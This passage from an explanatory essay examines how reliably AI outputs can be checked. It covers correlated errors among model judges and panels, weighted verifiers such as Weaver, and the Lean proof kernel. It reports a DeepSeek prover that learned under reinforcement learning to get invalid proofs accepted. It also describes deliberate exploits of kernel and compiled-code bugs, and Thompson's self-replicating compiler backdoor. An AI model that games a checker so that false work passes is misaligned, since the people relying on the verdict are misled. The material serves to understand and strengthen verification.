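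More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. At those rates, when one judge is wrong, another is wrong about the same pair roughly 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07.

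Errors in the answer key could explain much of this. When the key is wrong, good judges all disagree with it, and the researchers count that as a shared error. Suppose the key is wrong on 4% of pairs and each judge is actually wrong on 5%, independently of the others. The judges would score about 91%, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.40. The correlation between one of these judges and a weak judge that is wrong a third of the time would be about 0.09, close to the 0.07 that the researchers found. Hossain and colleagues flipped some labels at random and saw little effect, but they report this for the open-weight judges, which made so many errors that a few wrong labels made little difference.

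### When a weaker checker helps more

If strong models share this many errors, a weaker checker can be the better choice. Suppose a generator gives 1,000 answers, and 800 are right. A strong verifier accepts 95% of right answers and normally 10% of wrong ones, but it shares 60% of this generator's errors and accepts all of those. A weak verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them.

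| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, if it shared no errors | 760 | 20 | 97% | 94% |
| Strong, sharing 60% of the errors | 760 | 128 | 86% | 83% |
| Weak but independent | 640 | 60 | 91% | 78% |
| Strong (sharing 60%) and weak must both accept | 608 | 38 | 94% | 77% |

The weak verifier catches more wrong answers, even though more of its verdicts are mistaken. The strong one catches fewer once it shares more than about 28% of the generator's errors. But the weak verifier also rejects 160 right answers, four times as many as the strong one, which matters a lot if the generator can't try again.

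Somebody who tested the strong verifier on answers from an unrelated generator would expect a precision of 97% and get 86%.

### Combining several models

A panel of models seems a natural way to get independent opinions, but the number of judges can be misleading. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel's average verdict varies as much as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

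independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. Unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time.

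Kohli also found that the best single judge roughly matched the panel on one dataset and beat it on two others, by 84% to 78% in one case. But finding the best judge requires an answer key. The correct answers here were the majority verdicts of 100 people on sentences that people often disagree about, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

A panel can be useful even when it has few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product descriptions and estimated that they were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat each of its members. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, adding five small open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to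 91.5%. The three best judges alone reached 93.3%, so a weak judge's independence doesn't always justify giving it an equal vote.

In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) described Weaver, a system that gives better verifiers more weight. Weaver used 33 open models to choose among 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave to each question. Across four benchmarks, the first answer was right 68.4% of the time and the most common answer 72.2%. An unweighted average of ten highly ranked scoring models chose a right answer 69.1% of the time, and Weaver 87.7%. The best possible result was 91.9%, because on the other questions all 100 answers were wrong.

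Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree. A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose half of the answers are right, verifiers A, B and C make errors independently, and each is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. A agrees with B 74% of the time and with C 66% of the time, and B agrees with C 62% of the time.

1. For each verifier, let *x* be twice its accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1.
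2. For independent verifiers, twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their two *x* values. The three products are therefore 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C.
3. So A's *x* squared is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. If A does better than guessing, its *x* is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%.
4. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

This method doesn't need an answer key, but it fails if the verifiers share errors. Suppose B and C have the same accuracies as before but often make the same mistakes, so they agree 80% of the time. Because the method counts their shared errors as evidence of accuracy, it now estimates B's accuracy at 97%, C's at 82% and A's at only 75%, even though A is still the most accurate.

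The real system fits all 33 verifiers together, discards poor ones and uses true labels for 1% of the questions, but it also assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent. It evidently works well even though that assumption can't quite be true. The gains shrank as the researchers added more verifiers, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets more information from a single verifier's scores. A model that gives a score from 1 to 5 also gives a probability to each possible score. If it puts 60% on a 5 and 40% on a 4, the usual method records a 5, while the paper's method records the average, 4.6. On one pair of attempts at a task, the usual method gave a tie in 88 of 100 trials and preferred the correct attempt in the other 12. Averaging over a 20-point scale preferred the correct attempt in 77 trials and the faulty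 one in 23. Repeating the judgement and scoring separate criteria also helped, though the paper notes that repetition reduces random variation but not bias.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model, was used to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task in a benchmark of command-line work. This raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, while perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1%. So a weaker model from another company can improve a stronger one's results, but the benchmark has only 89 tasks, and the gain amounts to three of them. GPT-5.5 didn't judge its own attempts for comparison, so it's unclear whether the gain came from Gemini's independence.

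### Checks that bring in something new

All these verifiers are language models that judge mainly from what they learned in training. Other checks can add information that no model in the system had.

| Check | What it can add | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | Whatever it learned or reasons out differently | Errors that both models make |
| Running code | What the program actually does | Failures on inputs that nobody tried |
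| Measurement | A fact about the thing itself | Faults in the instrument, or in the choice of what to measure |
| Looking up a source | Facts that the models never learned | Mistakes in the source or in how a model reads it |
| Human expert | Experience and knowledge of what the user wants | Errors that people make too, or overlook when tired |

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, proposes grading verifiers by where their standard of correctness comes from. At level 0, the standard is a language model's own judgment. At level 1, it is a fixed rule taken from the question, such as the required format. At level 2, it is something independent of the model, such as a known answer, a measurement or the result of running a program. Levels 3 and 4 are for formal systems that can also establish that nothing is missing. Level 5 would do that for every possible question, which Yin argues is impossible.

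Checking what an answer contains is different from finding what it omits, though the two are easy to confuse. In one of Yin's experiments, a mathematics problem had two solutions, 0 and 2, and the model gave only 2. The program substituted 2 into the problem, found that it worked and passed the answer, because it had no way to detect that 0 was missing.

Yin puts a second language model at level 0, because its errors come from the same kind of process as the first model's. This is too strict for judging how much a check helps, since measured correlations between models range from almost nothing to more than a half. Yin accepts that the levels don't measure reliability. In one test, a level 0 filter blocked every attack on the system it guarded, although nothing guaranteed that it would. The scale is most useful as a reminder to ask what a verdict is based on.

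Running code gives the strongest evidence when the test compares the program with something the model didn't invent. Kwok and colleagues describe two attempts to speed up a database query without changing its results. In the successful attempt, the model waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two sets of results. In the failed one, it built a new database and never compared the results on the real one. A model's own tests can also repeat its mistakes. If it misreads a request to sort people by surname and sorts them by first name, its tests may well check for first-name order too.

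A measurement doesn't depend on a model's judgment, but it covers only what somebody has decided to measure. Yin describes a program that checks whether images are fit for printing. It compares measurements such as resolution with industry standards, but leaves a person to judge whether the design looks good. Looking up a source is also limited if a model chooses and interprets the source, because the search may not correct the model's misunderstanding.

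Human experts learned differently from language models, so they may notice different errors. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. That comparison favours people because it treated the human majority's verdict as correct, so it could not count errors that most annotators shared. Experts also miss errors. In Yin's study of diagnoses of invented patients, a simple rule about missing information caught an overconfident diagnosis that a human reviewer had marked correct.

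Even an independent checker is reliable only if it is given the right thing to check. Yin built a system in which a model split mathematics problems into parts and a conventional program checked them. The program correctly judged all 42 of its own test cases, but the full system solved only 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the model working alone solved all 20 each time. Yin attributes most of the failures to how the model split up the problems, which often led the program to check the wrong thing.

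## Does a proof checker end the regress?

The checking program in Yin's system worked, but a model often gave it the wrong thing to check. Proof assistants are the most developed checkers of this kind, and their results also depend on whether the checking program works and whether people have given it the right statement.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. This is a complete theorem:

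```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop)
    (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and lets P and Q be any two statements. The second introduces the assumption h, a proof of "P and Q". The claim, "Q and P", comes after the colon. The third line is the proof, which pairs the right half of h, which proves Q, with the left half, which proves P, in that order.

In Lean every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "whole number". Checking a proof means checking that the object has the right type. A small program called the kernel works out the type of each part from a fixed set of rules and compares the result with the statement. For example, if the statement is "Q and P" and the proof has its two halves in the wrong order, the result is "P and Q", and Lean rejects the proof. When a step is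 a calculation, the kernel carries it out, unlike the small models that accepted 5 + 8 = 16.

Few people write long proofs at this level of detail by hand. Most use tactics, which are programs that fill in missing steps, or ask a language model. Either may make many mistakes, but the kernel checks the finished proof the same way wherever it came from. If the kernel is a sound verifier, meaning that it never accepts a wrong proof, people can rely on its approval no matter how bad the generator is or how many attempts it makes. We learn much less from a rejection, because a true statement can have a bad proof.

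### Proofs that nobody has read

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Checking proofs of it used to take a lot of work. A prize offered in 1908 attracted 621 wrong attempts in its first year, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles spent a year trying to repair it and published the correct proof in 1995.

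In September 2026 Anthropic released a version of the proof that a computer can check. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, with occasional instructions from one researcher. It has 13 million lines, over five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. At first the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, and about 7% of the proof is left over from those failed efforts. The leftover material is no reason to doubt the proof if the kernel works.

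Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so a careless reader can mistake an unfinished proof for a complete one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that its proof has no such placeholders and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. One axiom treats statements that imply each other as equal, another lets a proof pick an object from any non-empty collection, and the third concerns treating equivalent objects as the same.

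The next big success exposed errors in published work. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and mathematicians needed about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles, to prove that they had a complete list. They announced in 1983 that they had finished, but a gap remained until a 1,221-page paper filled it in 2004, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

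In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the whole classification, described in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026). Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Huxiu reports that the work uncovered 34 major logical errors. The project's page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), singles out only one, in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to Huxiu, the argument dates from 1986 and relies on a claim that is false for the group PSL₂(49). The classification still holds because the AI system and two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, proved a new theorem that filled the gap.

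Some proofs have never existed in a form that people could check. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written in about 17 million lines of Lean. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Alpöge said a printed version would be far too long for anyone to check. The next day the non-profit that develops Lean announced that it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof. Anyone who accepts the proof on that basis is relying heavily on the kernel.

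### The Collatz "disproof"

The kernel also needs checking, because it is a program and has had bugs. The best-known case involves the Collatz conjecture, which is about a rule that halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. The conjecture is that applying this rule repeatedly to any positive whole number eventually gives 1. Starting from 6, for example, the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

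On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof, produced with AI assistance, that Lean's kernel accepted. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different language, Rust, accepted it too. The disproof was wrong, and Lean's developers explained why in a postmortem that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The official kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. The old nanoda checked that part but omitted a different check. Kumar's disproof passed both kernels because the part that the official kernel skipped contained something that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

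Lean's release notes of 28 July (Lean, 2026) warned that the bug, which had nothing to do with Collatz, could make the kernel accept any theorem, including a contradiction. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

The bug is unlikely to have affected honest proofs. When someone writes a definition in the usual way, another part of Lean checks it before the kernel does and would have caught the fault. The disproof bypassed that check by using a special program to send its definition straight to the kernel. This qualifies the claim that the prover need not be trustworthy, because while the kernel had the bug, its verdict was much more reliable for proofs from people who weren't trying to exploit it.

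A language model can exploit a flaw in a proof checker without intending to cheat. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) discusses a DeepSeek model that got Lean to accept invalid proofs, though not through a bug in the kernel. Another participant in the discussion explained that reinforcement learning rewards a model for whatever the checker accepts, so once the model exploits a flaw by chance, it learns to do so again. A trained prover can therefore regularly trigger a bug that random mistakes might almost never trigger.

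### Repairs and rival kernels

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers posted a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. A bug like this need not leave earlier results in doubt, because a Lean proof is a file that anyone can run through the corrected kernel.

The developers also looked for related faults. Lean's August release notes list twelve changes under kernel soundness and robustness. Five fixed faults that could have let Lean accept a false statement. Two of those faults, including the Collatz bug, could also get a false proof past Lean's *Comparator*, a tool for judging proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator can run nanoda as a second kernel, but this is optional.

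AI is making such bugs easier to find. A few days before the Collatz case, Lean had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Kumar's disproof combined two bugs that had been reported within about a week of each other. Kumar thought this was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had become strong enough to find the kernel bug. Easier discovery of bugs is a danger to people who use old versions, but it should make the kernel more reliable for everyone else if those who find bugs report them.

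Lean also has a public Kernel Arena, which runs rival kernels on the same tests. In late November 2026 it had 36 entries, some of them variants of one program, written in languages including Haskell, C# and COBOL. The tests included 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Fifteen entries, including the official kernel and nanoda, rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* describes a test for the kind of omission behind the Collatz disproof, and one experimental entry still failed it.

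Rechecking Mathlib with a second proof checker takes little computation. The official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time, and the fastest checker takes about one minute.

But two kernels can have the same bug. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) is a kernel written in Lean, and it had the Collatz bug too, because Carneiro based it on the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that Lean4Lean isn't really independent. Shared errors between language models are the same problem.

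Lean4Lean also lets people state and prove theorems in Lean about how a kernel behaves. Carneiro has proved parts of the kernel correct and found a soundness bug in the process. Such proofs can't remove all doubt, because a faulty kernel might accept a faulty proof of its own correctness, and Lean can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Independent kernels protect better against accidents than against attacks. To be accepted, a proof with an accidental mistake would have to trigger a bug in each kernel, which is very unlikely. Someone who knows of a bug in each can look for a proof that triggers both. The Collatz disproof triggered both, but it needed two unrelated bugs, one of which was already gone from the current version of nanoda.

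### A very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Lean can also appear to approve a false proof when its kernel is working correctly. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits in a screenshot. The firm found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of reviewing code, according to its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*.

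Lean can evaluate an expression from its logical definition or, much faster, by running compiled code. In one case the two methods gave different results. If a program asked for a tiny piece of text from an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code gave the whole original text. Trail of Bits could use both methods to "prove" that an empty string was equal to a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same bug could be used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

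A proof that uses compiled code in this way in effect assumes, as an extra axiom, that the compiled code gave the right result. Anyone who listed this proof's axioms in Lean would see four instead of the standard three. The kernel had correctly checked that the theorem followed from the axioms, but one of them was false. Somebody therefore needs to look at the list of axioms, which takes a moment, or have a program compare it with the standard three.

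### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even with the right axioms and a perfect kernel, a theorem may not mean what it seems to mean. Rute gives an example that amounts to this:

```
local instance : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem strange : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line makes the plus sign stand for multiplication of whole numbers. The second line therefore means 1 × 0 = 0, which is true, but Lean displays it as 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, and other kernels would too.

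This trick is easy to spot in two lines, but not in 13 million. A statement can also be too weak without any trick. In a talk in June 2026, Lean's developers described how an AI had converted zlib, a widely used compression program, into Lean and proved it correct. The theorem was that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original. That property is important, but a program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also have it. The theorem alone therefore doesn't establish that the converted program compresses data, though it presumably does, since it also passed zlib's tests.

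People therefore have to read the statement, the definitions of its terms, and the definitions those rely on, until they reach something they already understand. They don't have to read the proof or any definitions that appear only there.

Checking the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is quick, because it uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Anthropic also used a program to confirm that its statement matched the one already in Mathlib. Rute recommends such a comparison for any proof from an untrusted source, but adds that the reference statement must be correct, and that someone should write it independently of the proof and test it thoroughly.

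The classification of finite simple groups takes much more reading. The list includes groups "of Lie type" and 26 exceptional groups, all of which need definitions. If a careless definition counted every finite simple group as a group of Lie type, the theorem would be trivially true and mathematicians would learn nothing from it.

A language model could help by explaining the definitions or looking for odd ones. But if nobody else reads them, we are again relying on a model's verdict.

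A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that an accompanying paper is correct. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed a month later that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs, in which case Lean has checked only one.

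### Who compiled the kernel?

Suppose that people have read every line of the kernel's source code and found it correct. A computer doesn't run the source code directly. A compiler first translates it into machine code, and a dishonest compiler could add something. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how in "Reflections on Trusting Trust" (1984):

1. Change a compiler so that, when it compiles the program that handles logins, it makes that program accept a secret password.
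2. Change it again so that, when it compiles its own source code, it adds both changes to the new compiler.
3. Compile the changed compiler and install it. Then remove the changes from the source code.

The source code no longer shows either change, but the installed compiler will put both into every new copy of itself. Recompiling doesn't help, because it means using the sabotaged compiler. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they didn't entirely create themselves, and noted that the same attack could work through other tools or the hardware. This is a practical version of the regress, since a trustworthy compiler seems to need another trustworthy compiler to produce it.

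In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a way to detect the attack, which he developed further in his 2009 dissertation. The test checks a suspect compiler, A, that was supposedly produced by compiling its own source code with itself. It also requires a second compiler, T, from somewhere else.

1. Use T to compile A's source code. Call the result B. Its machine code will differ from A's, because T translates differently, but it should behave as the source code specifies.
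2. Use B to compile the same source code again. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit. If A is honest, they should be identical, because both came from the same source code and from compilers that behave in the same way. If A has Thompson's changes and T doesn't, they will differ.

This works only if the compiler always produces the same output from the same input. T can be a poor compiler, and can even contain other sabotage, as long as it lacks the sabotage in A. Wheeler's test therefore doesn't require an endless series of compilers, each checking the next. It shows that A matches its source code, but people must still read that code to check it for sabotage.

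Checking a proof with kernels written in different languages gives some of the same protection. If a C++ compiler secretly made the official kernel accept false proofs, it would normally not affect a kernel written in Haskell.

### What is left to trust

Someone who accepts the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without reading it still relies on several things:

- The statement and its definitions mean what they should.
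- Lean's logic is consistent, including the three axioms.
- The proof doesn't exploit bugs in every kernel that checked it.
- The compilers and computers that ran those kernels didn't produce a false approval.

None of these is certain, but accepting them all takes far less trust than accepting the word of the agents that wrote the proof. To trust the agents, he would have to believe that they made no serious mistake in 13 million lines, and he would need new grounds for that belief each time they wrote another proof. The kernel stays the same when the next proof comes from a different model, and it is small enough for people to study closely and rewrite in other languages. Fixing a bug in it improves the checking of every proof.

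The time it takes to read a theorem's statement doesn't grow with the length of its proof either. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem would take the same few minutes to read if the proof were a thousand times longer. Unlike the other items, a statement's meaning can't be checked by any kernel, and somebody has to read the statement of each new theorem.
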